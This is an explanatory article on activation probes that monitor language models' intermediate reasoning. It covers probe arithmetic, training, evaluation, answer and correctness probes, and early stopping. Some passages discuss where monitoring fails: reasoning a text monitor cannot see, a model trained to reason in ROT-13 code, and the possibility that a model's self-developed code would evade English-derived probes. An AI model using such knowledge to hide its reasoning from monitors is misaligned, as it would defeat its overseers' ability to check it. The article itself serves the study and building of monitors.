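# Semantic probes inside neural networks: monitoring intermediate reasoning during inference, and what it costs

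## What a probe is and what it reads

A semantic probe is a small classifier that reads numbers inside a neural network as it runs and turns them into something a person can understand, such as the answer a language model is likely to give or whether its last reasoning step was wrong. It leaves the network's own computation unchanged. "Semantic probe" is more a description than an established term; researchers mostly write "activation probe" or "linear probe", and some use "intrinsic guardrail" for a probe that serves as a safety filter. "Intrinsic guardrail" comes from *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), which describes one that checks the user's intent, the safety of the reply and the risk of made-up facts, using numbers the model computes anyway.

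### Layers, tokens and hidden states

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights fixed during training, and passes on a new list. The list passed between two layers is called a hidden state, or activation. It is held in memory briefly and never shown to users, and a probe reads a copy of it.

Most language models are transformers. They split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keep a separate vector (a list of numbers) for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector, the residual stream, as the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers so far have added to it. A typical layer adds to the vector twice. Its attention part brings in information from other token positions, and its multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes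 what is already at the position. GPT-3 has 96 such layers. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

Each layer adds to the residual stream rather than replacing it, so a result that one layer writes stays there until a later layer removes it. A probe at layer 20 can therefore detect something the model computed at layer 12. This is one reason the residual stream has become what *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) calls the standard place to probe.

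The vector's individual entries mean little by themselves. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and leave the model's behaviour exactly the same. So there is no reason to expect a particular entry to stand for "Texas". A concept more plausibly corresponds to a direction, which is a particular mixture of many entries. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, review the hypothesis that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by using directions that are almost at right angles. If that is right, the concepts interfere with each other slightly, and a probe for one will pick up traces of others.

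The residual stream at the first layer holds little more than the identity of the current token. At the last layer, multiplying the stream by one fixed matrix gives a score for every possible next token, as *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains. Probes usually read the stream at a layer in between.

A model generates text in two phases. In the first, prefill, it processes the whole prompt in one or more passes. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) explains that each prompt token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, and that every attention layer caches two vectors per token, a key and a value, for later tokens to use. In the second phase, decode, the model produces one token per step, feeds it back in as input, and adds one entry per layer to the cache.

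A 1,000-token prompt gives a probe 1,000 hidden states to read at each layer before the model starts its reply. The last prompt token is a popular choice of tap (the layer and token position from which a probe reads) because it is the only prompt position that can draw on the entire prompt. During decode, each further token adds one hidden state per layer.

### Results that exist before any text

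A model can carry out the early steps of a multi-step question in a single pass through its layers, without writing them down. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". Texas appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the researchers found that internal features for Texas were active while the model produced its answer. When they suppressed those features and switched on the ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

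The swap is better evidence than the reading, because a pattern that merely accompanied the answer could have been changed without changing the answer. The researchers also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step one, and they report that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The example shows that such intermediate results exist, but not how common they are.

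Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a similar case. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answers 8, and "spider" appears partway through the layers. Replacing the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changes the answer to 6. The paper uses a lens, which calculates from the model's own weights which words a hidden state makes more likely later on. Lindsey and colleagues used a large dictionary of learned features. Neither method is a probe in the usual sense, because neither starts from examples labelled with the property of interest.

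### The linear probe

The simplest probe multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is the constant, and p is the probability the probe assigns to some property, such as "this step is correct".

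Suppose a toy hidden state has three entries, h = (0.5, −1.0, 2.0), and a probe has weights w = (1.0, 0.5, 0.8) and bias b = −1.2. The products are 0.5, −0.5 and 1.6, which add up to 1.6. Adding b gives 0.4, and the sigmoid of 0.4 is about 0.60. If the third entry of h were 1.0 instead of 2.0, the total would be −0.4 and the probability about 0.40. The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and b sets how far along it a state must lie before the probability passes one half. A real probe does the same calculation with hundreds or thousands of entries.

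Whoever runs the probe also picks a threshold. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), the system can intervene instead of continuing to generate when the score is above the threshold. The toy example is flagged at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9. For more than two categories, the weights become a matrix with one row per category. Some probes are themselves small neural networks.

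### Training a probe and testing it

A probe is trained on labeled examples. For instance, the data in *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) included 10,662 sentences from film reviews, each marked positive or negative. Khatri ran them through three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, and saved the residual stream at four depths and four token positions: the last prompt token and the 5th, 10th and 20th generated tokens. Khatri then trained the probes on these saved activations, keeping the language models' weights frozen.

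Fitting means lowering a penalty called cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. In the toy example, the penalty is about 0.51 if the property was present and about 0.91 if it was absent. If it was present, the probe's probability was 0.40 below the target of 1, so the fitting procedure adds a small multiple of h to w, in proportion to that shortfall, and raises b. With a step size of 0.1, w becomes (1.02, 0.46, 0.88), b becomes −1.16, and the probability for the same hidden state rises from 0.60 to about 0.66. The procedure repeats this many times over all the training examples.

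A probe with thousands of weights can memorise its training examples, so its accuracy should be measured on examples not used in training. Khatri trained the probes on 8,530 of the film sentences, used 1,066 to decide when to stop training, and tested them on the remaining 1,066. Accuracy on the test sentences ranged from 74% to 87%, depending on the type of probe and the token position. On a second task, detecting spam text messages, it ranged from 91% to 99%.

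A held-out score measures a probe's performance only on data like the test data. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind deliberately used test sets that differed from the training data, and found that probes trained on short prompts failed to generalise to long ones. The numbers a probe receives can also vary for the same prompt, because servers process requests in batches of different sizes, which changes the rounding. Khatri found that this changed the probe's classification in 0.076% of cases at the last prompt token, and in 12.9% of cases where rounding had led the model to generate different words. The higher figure is less concerning than it seems because the probe was then classifying different text.

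Accuracy also depends on the threshold, so researchers often report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* gives this definition for medical tests, and it applies unchanged to probes. Suppose three positive cases score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two negative cases score 0.5 and 0.2. The positive case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

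A probe can have a high AUROC and still raise many false alarms when its target is rare. If 10 requests in 10,000 are harmful, and a probe catches 9 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest, it raises about 109 flags, of which 9 are correct. Its AUROC could still be well above 0.9.

### From studying networks to watching them run

The method goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which studied image classifiers. At each layer, Alain and Bengio fitted a separate linear classifier to predict what the image showed. They blocked the gradient, the training signal that determines which way each weight moves, from passing from the probes into the network, so fitting the probes did not change the network. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points at once.

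In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the probe's error was 0.99 at the input, 0.94 after the first block of layers and 0.31 after the last, and it fell at almost every step between. A linear probe measures how much of the information in a layer is in a form that a weighted sum can use. That amount increased with depth, even though a later layer cannot contain more information about the image than the earlier layers it receives everything from. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as raw code. The code contains at least as much information, but someone who needs to escape the lion can use only the photograph.

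They also found that, in a small network for recognising handwritten digits, layers with random weights cut the probe's error from 8% to 2% before any training. A good probe score is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned to compute the property in question.

Bereska and Gavves class probing with methods that search a network's representations for high-level concepts. For some years researchers used probes mostly to study finished models, but they have since trained them to detect false statements, deception and hidden "sleeper agent" behaviour. Google DeepMind now runs probes in the public versions of Gemini to catch people seeking help with cyberattacks.

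Monitoring a model as it runs is harder than studying it offline. A researcher can compare averages over a whole dataset, while a monitor has to classify a single request quickly, using unlabelled text. Research tools also generally run one experiment at a time, whereas a busy server processes tokens from many users in a single pass, so the software has to track which hidden state belongs to which user. Khatri's Undercurrent library handles this tracking. It can run a probe inline, so that the probe can stop a reply before the next token, or asynchronously, for observation only.

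### Early exits, text monitors and self-reports

An early exit, like a probe, is a small output head on an intermediate layer, and it can do the same arithmetic as a probe. It predicts the network's final answer, and if its confidence is high enough, the remaining layers don't run. *Towards an Optimal Control Foundation of Early Exits* (2026) describes a training scheme that minimises a weighted sum of the errors at the exits and at the final output, so training the exits also changes the network's weights. Training a probe leaves those weights unchanged, and the probe can predict a label unrelated to the network's task.

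A text monitor is a separate model, such as Llama Guard, that reads prompts and replies and classifies them by hazard. It works with any language model, but it reads only text. It could read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, and still miss the "Texas" in the Dallas example, because the model never wrote it. Text monitors are also expensive. Kramár and colleagues note that a monitor as capable as the model it monitors could double the cost, whereas a probe reuses hidden states the model has already computed.

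However, the probe's dependence on those hidden states is a drawback. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), which presents a standalone text filter, argues that a probe works with only one model, cannot screen a request before that model starts processing it, and cannot be used with a closed model whose internals are inaccessible.

The remaining alternative is to ask the model about itself, but the question becomes part of the conversation and may change the state being measured. *Don't Ask* (2026) studied this problem by asking models to rate, for example, how happy they were from 0 to 9, and comparing the rating with a probe's average score over the model's previous reply, before the question appeared. The researchers also took probe scores after the rating question and after the user's real next message, to separate the effect of the question from the ordinary course of the conversation.

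A model's self-reports can be accurate. When Anthropic's researchers had Claude silently pick a sport, the lens showed "soccer" before Claude named it, and swapping in the pattern for "rugby" changed Claude's report to match. But the same work found that Claude was less able to report on internal patterns outside the small set that the lens picks up. A probe needs labelled examples and a hidden state from which a simple classifier can tell them apart, but it doesn't need the model to be able to describe that state.

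## Reading intermediate results and the answer taking shape

To train a probe for an intermediate result, researchers need the correct value of that result in every training example. These values are hard to supply for everyday questions, because a model may reach an answer such as "Austin" by several routes and nobody can be sure which steps it took. They are easier to supply for synthetic arithmetic, since a short program can compute what each step should produce.

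### An intermediate value in a model that reasons without text

Some models reason in hidden vectors instead of words. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) describes two of them, Coconut and CODI. After a special token that opens the reasoning, the model feeds the vector it has just computed back in as the next input, without turning it into a word. It does this a fixed number of times and then answers. Researchers call these vectors latent tokens. This reasoning produces no text to monitor, so a probe is one of the few ways to follow it.

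Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, probed a very small CODI model with three layers and hidden states of 256 numbers. CODI trains one network both as a teacher, which writes out every step before the answer, and as a student, which produces six latent tokens instead. Training pulls the student's hidden state just before the answer towards the teacher's, so that the student learns to reach the same state without writing the steps.

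In the simplest version of the task, the model receives three numbers between 1 and 49 and has to apply the same rule twice:

s2 = x1 · x2 + 1 (mod 50)

s3 = s2 · x3 + 1 (mod 50)

"Mod 50" means keeping only the remainder after division by 50. For the inputs 7, 9 and 6, the first line gives 64, which leaves 14, and the second gives 14 · 6 + 1 = 85, which leaves the answer, s3 = 35. Liang and Pan call the intermediate value, s2 = 14, the bridge state. A model that works step by step has to compute it, although it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

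Their probe was linear, with one output for each of the 50 possible values, so random guessing would be right 2% of the time. They trained a separate probe for every quantity, layer and token position. They started with about 5,000 examples, removed those the model answered wrongly, and held back a fifth of the rest to test each probe.

The probe could read s2 after the second of the three layers, at the token that opens the reasoning, before the model had produced any latent tokens. The value stayed readable through all six latent tokens, with a probe score close to 1. The probe could not read the last input, x3, in the latent tokens, but could read it at the answer position with a score of about 0.85. The model seems to compute s2 early, copy x3 directly to the answer position, and combine the two there. The logit lens, which applies the model's own output matrix to earlier hidden states,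 gave similar results for s2, assigning it an average probability of between 0.36 and 0.71 at each latent token.

The answer may no longer depend on s2 at a position where s2 can still be read. Liang and Pan replaced single hidden states with ones from a prompt that had the same x3 but a different s2. The model then gave the other prompt's answer in 90% of cases when the replaced state was at the opening token, but in only 0.5% when it was at the fifth latent token, where s2 was still easy to read.

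With two steps, the model computes the intermediate value and uses it. With three steps, both intermediate values appeared in most training runs. With four or more steps, the latent tokens held only the last intermediate value, or sometimes the last two, even at 31 steps. Giving the model up to 20 latent tokens made little difference.

This happens because multiplying by 10 modulo 50 can only give 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40. Ten different earlier values lead to each result, and later steps can't recover which one it was. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 merge values in this way. The answer to a long problem therefore depends mostly on the last few inputs, and a model can do fairly well by tracking only those. This shortcut doesn't work with a prime modulus such as 41, because every multiplier keeps all the values distinct. With modulus 41, even the last intermediate value disappeared from the latent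 tokens, and accuracy on problems of up to 32 numbers was 9%, compared with 44% for modulus 50. A model of the same size that wrote out its steps scored 100% on both.

Liang and Pan saw the same pattern when they replaced the arithmetic with arbitrary lookup tables, only some of which merged values. So a probe that finds no early intermediate values may be working correctly on a model that skipped those steps. The place to look also varies between models. An ordinary three-layer transformer, trained only on the answers and without latent tokens, held each intermediate value at the position of the next input. A five-layer version showed little or no trace of these values.

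It is less clear how much of this carries over to realistic problems. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* cites preliminary evidence from school-type maths that, when a model answered correctly, the result of a step could appear among the five most likely words that a lens read from a latent token.

### An answer ahead of the written reasoning

Most reasoning models still write their reasoning as text, and the obvious thing to probe for in these models is the final answer. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examines when a probe can first read that answer and whether the text reveals it at the same time. Most of the team works at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models.

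The experiments used two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and GPT-OSS with 120 billion, and two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, which usually take several steps of reasoning. The aim was always to predict the option the model would eventually choose, correct or not.

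They compared three ways of doing this at each point in the reasoning:

- An attention probe reads the hidden states of all the tokens so far. It learns how much weight each one deserves, pools them accordingly, and outputs a probability for each option. The researchers trained one probe per layer on MMLU questions, cutting the reasoning off at random points so that the probe would work at any stage.
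- Forced answering cuts the reasoning short, inserts the marker that ends it and the opening of an answer, and reads the probabilities that the model itself gives to A, B, C and D.
- A text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sees only the question and the reasoning so far. It has to name the option that the other model is heading for, or reply "N/A" if the text doesn't show one. Its instructions forbid it from solving the question itself.

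On MMLU, probes could predict DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer almost from the start. The best attention probe, at layer 32, was correct 88% of the time, averaged over all positions in the reasoning, compared with about 28% by chance. Probes at layers 20 to 60 could predict the answer, and the successful ones beat chance while the model was still processing the question. Forced answering was also accurate from the beginning. The text monitor reached similar accuracy only later, because the early text did not favour any option.

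A linear probe that read one token at a time reached only 32% at the same layer. Boppana and colleagues conclude that only a few tokens hold the model's answer, so a probe has to find them. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports a similar result. The researchers copied single hidden states from a chain of thought into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. On average, only 17% of the states from Llama 3.1 8B and 28% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B produced the right answer.

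An attention probe is more powerful than a linear one, so it may partly answer the questions itself. To check this, Boppana and colleagues trained one on random labels, and it scored 28%. This result is less reassuring than it seems, because nothing can predict random labels on questions it has not seen. Forced answering is better evidence because it uses no extra trained component and also found the answer early. The 88% figure is probably slightly too high as well, because it comes from the best-performing layer.

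On the harder GPQA questions, all three methods instead started low and improved gradually. To quantify the contrast, the researchers measured how steeply the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rose during the reasoning, and took the difference between the two slopes. A difference near zero means that the text reveals the answer about as fast as it forms inside the model. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS, it was only about half as large on GPQA (0.227) as on MMLU (0.435).

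The probes were initially trained without GPQA questions, which could partly explain their slow start. They averaged 68% on GPQA for DeepSeek-R1 and 51% for GPT-OSS, and further training on 19 GPQA questions hardly changed either figure. But forced answering, which needs no training, rose just as slowly, so poor transfer is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The researchers call reasoning "performative" when the model's answer is already readable with high confidence but the text continues as if the question were open. The term doesn't imply deception. In one example, about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe gave option B more than 90% before the reasoning began. It stayed above 90% while DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. In another example, on Python syntax, the probe climbed to 90% for option B. At step 38 the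 model identified the question as being about Python 3, and both the text and the probe switched to option C, so stopping the model at 90% would have given the wrong answer.

Changes of mind in the text do seem to be related to the probe's confidence. In 215 of 522 MMLU answers, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that. These answers contained fewer than half as many reconsiderations, sudden realisations and reversals per step as the others (0.020 compared with 0.045). However, the researchers could not match individual changes of mind to individual jumps in confidence. Whether a "wait" in the text came before or after a jump, or near one at all, varied between models and question sets and depended on how wide a window the researchers used.

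Smaller models reached their answers later. The average accuracy of the best probe on MMLU was 55% for a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters, 64% for 7 billion, 72% for 14 billion and 73% for 32 billion. For the smallest model, the probe began near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. Phones and laptops have to use models of about this size, so on those devices an answer probe has less to read early on, and the written reasoning is more informative. The comparison is somewhat rough because the probes failed at many layers of the 14 and 32 billion parameter models, possibly due to unstable training.

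An early answer also offers a way to save computation. The system can stop the reasoning once the probe is confident enough and use the probe's prediction as the answer. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater*, a shorter summary of the study, gives these results:

| Model | Questions | Reasoning tokens saved | Accuracy relative to full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA | 33.4% | 100.8% |
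| GPT-OSS | MMLU | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-OSS | GPQA | 26.1% | 98.2% |

The threshold for DeepSeek-R1 was 95% confidence. The apparent gain on GPQA amounts to about one question, as the test set had only 157. The approach relies on the probe being well calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 95% confidence are right about 95% of the time. The probe for DeepSeek-R1 was well calibrated on both sets of questions, but the probe for GPT-OSS was overconfident on GPQA.

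### Answers that appear only at the end

Other attempts to follow a model's belief about the answer have found much less. *Measuring beliefs of language models during chain of thought*, a LessWrong post, describes preliminary experiments on older models without special training in reasoning. The experiments could not show whether the models track and update beliefs as they write, and the next step planned was to try reasoning models such as o1 and R1. The models may have no such beliefs, or the probe may be unable to find them. On DeepSeek-R1, results differed between 32% and 88% depending only on the choice of probe.

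Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report a more informative negative result in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, based on tests of twelve kinds of task. Their probe passes a single hidden state through a small trained adapter and then through the model's own output matrix. They read layer 48 of 64 in Qwen3-32B, and layer 21 of 28 in a 7-billion-parameter model they trained on these tasks.

The Parity task asks whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. Guessing is right half the time, and the models do little better when they must answer without reasoning. While Qwen3-32B counted through the list, the probe stayed at chance until the last digit. The probability it gave the correct answer rose from 0.51 just before that digit to 0.94 just after it. For the smaller model, it rose from 0.51 to 0.97. The last digit can always flip the answer, so a model that counts one digit at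 a time can't determine the answer until it reaches that digit.

On questions about knowledge and common sense, the probe's accuracy rose within the first few tokens, much as in Goodfire's study. But the early reading was usually less accurate than the model's answer without reasoning. Xu and colleagues interpret it as a rough impression of the answer, not the outcome of a plan. They also let the model skip its reasoning whenever the probe was confident within the first five tokens. At a strict threshold, Qwen3-32B skipped it on 16% of common-sense questions, 12% of MMLU questions and no Parity questions, and overall accuracy fell by 0.03%. This saves far less reasoning than Goodfire's method, which can stop at any point.

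*Why2Speak* (2026) also found that a decision formed late, in this case a model's choice to act or abstain. Probes predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.68 at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, about the same as a text-only baseline (0.631). The AUROC was 0.976 at the end of the reasoning, but by then the model had written its explanation, so the probe may be picking up what the text already states.

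*Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used linear probes and found that models often settle on an answer before they write any reasoning. These probes always read the last token before the reasoning starts. That is probably an easier job than the one Goodfire's linear probe failed at, which was to work at any point in a long text.

The type of question seems to explain most of the disagreement. The answer is readable early if the model can recall it, but if the model has to work it out step by step, the answer is readable only once those steps are done.

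Just before a model writes a candidate answer, its hidden state must contain enough information to produce it. If that candidate happens to be the final answer, an answer probe will do well even if the model is only listing possibilities. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this by training two probes on the same hidden states, one to predict the next candidate the text would mention and one to predict the final answer.

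They first used synthetic puzzles and Qwen3.5-4B, reading its last layer, layer 32. At the token before the model first mentioned a wrong candidate, the first probe correctly identified that candidate 97% of the time, against a chance level of 23%. The second probe identified the final answer 22% of the time, against 19%. Results were similar at every layer tested from layer 20 upwards. Accuracy for the final answer rose as the model got closer to writing it in its conclusion, from 18% sixteen tokens before to 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before. On these puzzles, a high reading mostly meant that the model was about to write the answer.

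Han and colleagues then tried MMLU questions with a different model, Qwen3-8B, and an attention probe like Goodfire's. This time the final answer was easier to read than the next option. At layer 22, the probe beat a constant guess by 63 percentage points for the final answer and by 23 points for the next option. Before the text had mentioned any option, the lead for the final answer was already 40 points. Because the model, the task and the type of probe all changed, they can't say which of them reversed the result.

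The MMLU test also provides some evidence that an attention probe reads the model's answer rather than working out its own. On the 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the probe predicted the model's wrong answer 80% of the time and the correct answer 12% of the time. A probe that solved the questions itself should have predicted the correct answer more often.

### Concepts in encoded reasoning

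Sometimes a monitor only has to identify what the model is reasoning about, not the answer. This is harder when the reasoning isn't in readable language. Fang and Marks (2025) deliberately created such a case in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*. They trained a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to reason in ROT-13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "Paris" becomes "Cnevf". The model still gave its answers in English.

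The model correctly answered 72% of 50 questions of the same form. One asked for the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born. The model has to identify a person (Sally Ride) and a state (California) before it can name the capital.

Their concept probe involves no training. To build one for Sally Ride, they gave the model an empty reasoning section followed by her name in plain English, and saved the hidden state at the last token. They then subtracted the hidden states that random words produced, which removes whatever is common to all words in that position:

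p = h(Sally Ride) − h(random words)

To use the probe, they compared p with the hidden state h at each token of the encoded reasoning, using the cosine similarity:

similarity = (p · h) / (|p| |h|)

The cosine similarity is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The arithmetic is almost the same as for a linear probe, but the weights come from a single short prompt instead of thousands of labelled examples.

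The similarity peaked where the encoded text was discussing the concept. Fang and Marks compared it with a control aligned to random places in the text, and the difference was largest around layer 20 and shrank slowly in later layers. A direction taken from plain English therefore also detected the concept in encoded text, which suggests that the middle layers represent "Sally Ride" in much the same way however the model spells it.

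They report average similarities, not accuracy or AUROC, so it is unclear how many false alarms such a probe would raise if used to flag single tokens. The peak also coincides with the mention of the concept, so there is no evidence that the probe gives advance warning. Someone also has to choose the concept beforehand. Fang and Marks avoided this last problem with the logit lens, which needs no list of concepts. At around layer 58, it often showed the English translation of the word the model was spelling out in code, and a second language model could turn the resulting fragments into a readable version of the reasoning.

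ROT-13 is an easy test, however. The model learned it from encoded copies of the original model's English reasoning, and the training changed relatively few parameters, so its middle layers may have kept working in English. Fang and Marks warn that a model that developed its own code during reinforcement learning might represent concepts in a form further from English, and a probe built from an English name could then miss them.

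## Judging whether a reasoning step is correct

A correctness probe estimates the probability that an intermediate answer, or the latest reasoning step, is right. It is trained on questions with known answers. It differs from an answer probe, which predicts the answer a model will give, whether or not that answer is right. A system can use the correctness estimate to stop the model's reasoning once it has reached a good answer, or to choose between several attempts at the same question.

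### Marking intermediate answers

Reasoning models often reach an answer, write "wait", and try another route. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to judge each of these answers. They used six open models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, five of them smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and prepared the data as follows:

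1. They split the reasoning into paragraphs and started a new chunk at every paragraph containing an expression such as "wait", "alternatively" or "double-check".
2. Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted the answer that each chunk reached, if there was one, and compared it with the correct answer.
3. They merged chunks without an answer into the nearest chunk that had one.
4. They saved the last layer's hidden state at the last token of each chunk.

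Each training set had at most 1,000 problems, which gave several thousand chunks. The probe was either linear or a small network with 16 or 32 hidden units. The researchers kept the smallest of the ten most accurate candidates for each model and dataset, which was a linear probe in 15 of 24 cases.

Most of the intermediate answers were right. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama version on MATH, a set of competition problems, the share was 77%. A probe could therefore do fairly well by calling everything right, so the training penalty gives right answers less weight:

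loss = −(1/N) Σ [w · α · y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, p is the probe's probability, and w is the ratio of wrong answers to right ones, about 0.3 in this case. The researchers tuned the extra factor α.

The same imbalance makes accuracy a poor measure of the probe's performance. The Llama probe classified 80% of the MATH answers correctly, barely better than always predicting "right", so its AUROC of 0.84 is more informative. On AIME, a harder competition, its accuracy was 85%, but only 37% of the answers it classified as right were right. Its AUROC was 0.80 on AIME, 0.82 on the school problems of GSM8K and 0.67 on logic puzzles. The probe for a 32-billion-parameter model had an AUROC above 0.9 on AIME, but the test had only 104 chunks from 25 problems.

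Zhang and colleagues also measured calibration, using the expected calibration error. They grouped predictions with similar probabilities, took the gap in each group between the average probability and the share of answers that were right, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If a group of 100 answers has an average probability of 0.8 and 73 are right, its gap is 0.07. The error was 0.10 or less in 21 of the 24 cases and 0.14 in the worst. So on familiar kinds of question, roughly 80% of the answers that score 0.8 are right.

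### Correctness before the answer is written

A chunk can run to hundreds of tokens before it reaches its answer. To find out how early the signal appears, Zhang and colleagues trained a probe on hidden states at the end of each paragraph in a chunk, labelling each one by whether the next answer would be right. For the Llama model on MATH, the probe's accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through the chunk, 69% halfway, 74% at the 95% mark and 79% at its best. Nearly all the improvement came in the first and last tenths.

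Those early accuracies are weak evidence on their own, since always predicting "right" would score close to 77%. But the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the balance of right and wrong answers, rose in a similar way. The calibration error reached its minimum of 0.03 about 60% of the way through.

An early signal might only mean that the question is hard. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) examined this possibility. A linear probe applied to Qwen2.5-3B at the end of its first reasoning step predicted whether the final answer would be wrong, with an AUROC of 0.79. The test used only 89 solutions, so the true value could plausibly lie between 0.63 and 0.84. A classifier that used only the words of the first step scored 0.59.

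To separate difficulty from error, they sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems and compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. With the 3-billion-parameter model, wrong solutions averaged an error score of 0.48 and right ones 0.28. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the averages were 0.50 and 0.45. Difficulty can't explain the whole signal in the smaller model, but it may explain most of it in the larger one. Only 18 problems per model had both right and wrong solutions, so both comparisons are weak evidence.

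### Stopping when the answer is good enough

Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, give an example of the tokens early stopping could save. They asked Qwen3-32B for Allen's age in ten years, given the ratio of two ages and their sum. The correct answer is 109. When they interrupted the reasoning at intervals and asked for an answer, the model gave 99 at the start, 112 after 256 tokens, 119 after 384 and 109 after 512. The full reasoning ran to 1,060 tokens, and the second half confirmed an answer the model could already give.

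Zhang and colleagues tested stopping early with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH. They went through the intermediate answers in order and accepted the first one whose probability of being correct, as estimated by the probe, exceeded a threshold. Full reasoning was right 88.6% of the time. A threshold of 0.85 saved 24% of the tokens with an accuracy of 88.2%, a loss of about two questions in 500. A threshold of 0.9 saved 19% with no loss of accuracy. Stopping every question after the same number of intermediate answers gave an accuracy of 82.5%, compared with 87.4% for the probe at a threshold of 0.8, which used about the same number of tokens.

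This test replayed finished reasoning in which Gemini had already located the answers. A live system has to locate them itself, and under this scheme it can detect the end of a chunk only when the model begins the next one.

The probe in *TERMINATOR* (2026) also reads the last layer, but it predicts whether the model's final answer has already appeared in the reasoning, rather than whether a step is correct. Its training labels can therefore come from the model's own output. Such a probe will stop the reasoning at a wrong answer if the model would have given that answer anyway. Stopping there doesn't reduce accuracy relative to full reasoning, but the probe can't detect the error.

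Comparing any of these methods only with full reasoning can make it look better than it is, because a simple token limit also saves a lot. Across 15 combinations of model and task, Dong and colleagues found that such a limit saved 20.5% of tokens on average, while a learned stopping rule saved 22.7%. Their rule uses provisional answers rather than hidden states, so the result doesn't transfer directly to probes, but a token limit is still the baseline a probe should beat. The difference between the two methods also varied widely. With Qwen3-32B, and with at most 5% of questions lost to early stopping, the learned rule saved 17 percentage points more than the limit on GSM8K but 14.3 points less on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro.

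*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports more favourable results for probes. It compared a probe with cutting the reasoning at a fixed fraction of its length, between 50% and 95%. The fixed cut lost more accuracy on every dataset that differed from the training data, and the gap was largest on AIME 2025, where the reasoning is longest. A live system couldn't cut at a fixed fraction because the length of the reasoning isn't known in advance.

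### Process reward models and ReProbe

The usual tool for judging single steps is a process reward model, a separate language model trained to score how likely the reasoning so far is to lead to a correct solution to a given question. An outcome reward model scores only the complete solution. Process reward models typically have 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, so they need a lot of compute, like other text monitors.

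Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2026), in *ReProbe*, replaced it with a probe of fewer than 10 million parameters. They built two versions. One reads the hidden states of all layers at every token of a step. The other reads how much attention each token pays to the five tokens before it, in all layers, together with the model's scores for the most likely next tokens. From either input, the probe computes its estimate in four stages:

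1. A linear layer shrinks each token's numbers to a vector of 512 entries.
2. One transformer layer lets the tokens of the step exchange information.
3. The probe averages the resulting vectors into a single vector for the step.
4. A two-layer classifier turns that vector into the probability that the step is correct.

For training data, the researchers had the model write three solutions to each of 10,800 maths problems. Either DeepSeek-R1 or the model itself then marked every step, given the correct answer. Self-marking removes the need for a larger model, but the problems must still have known answers.

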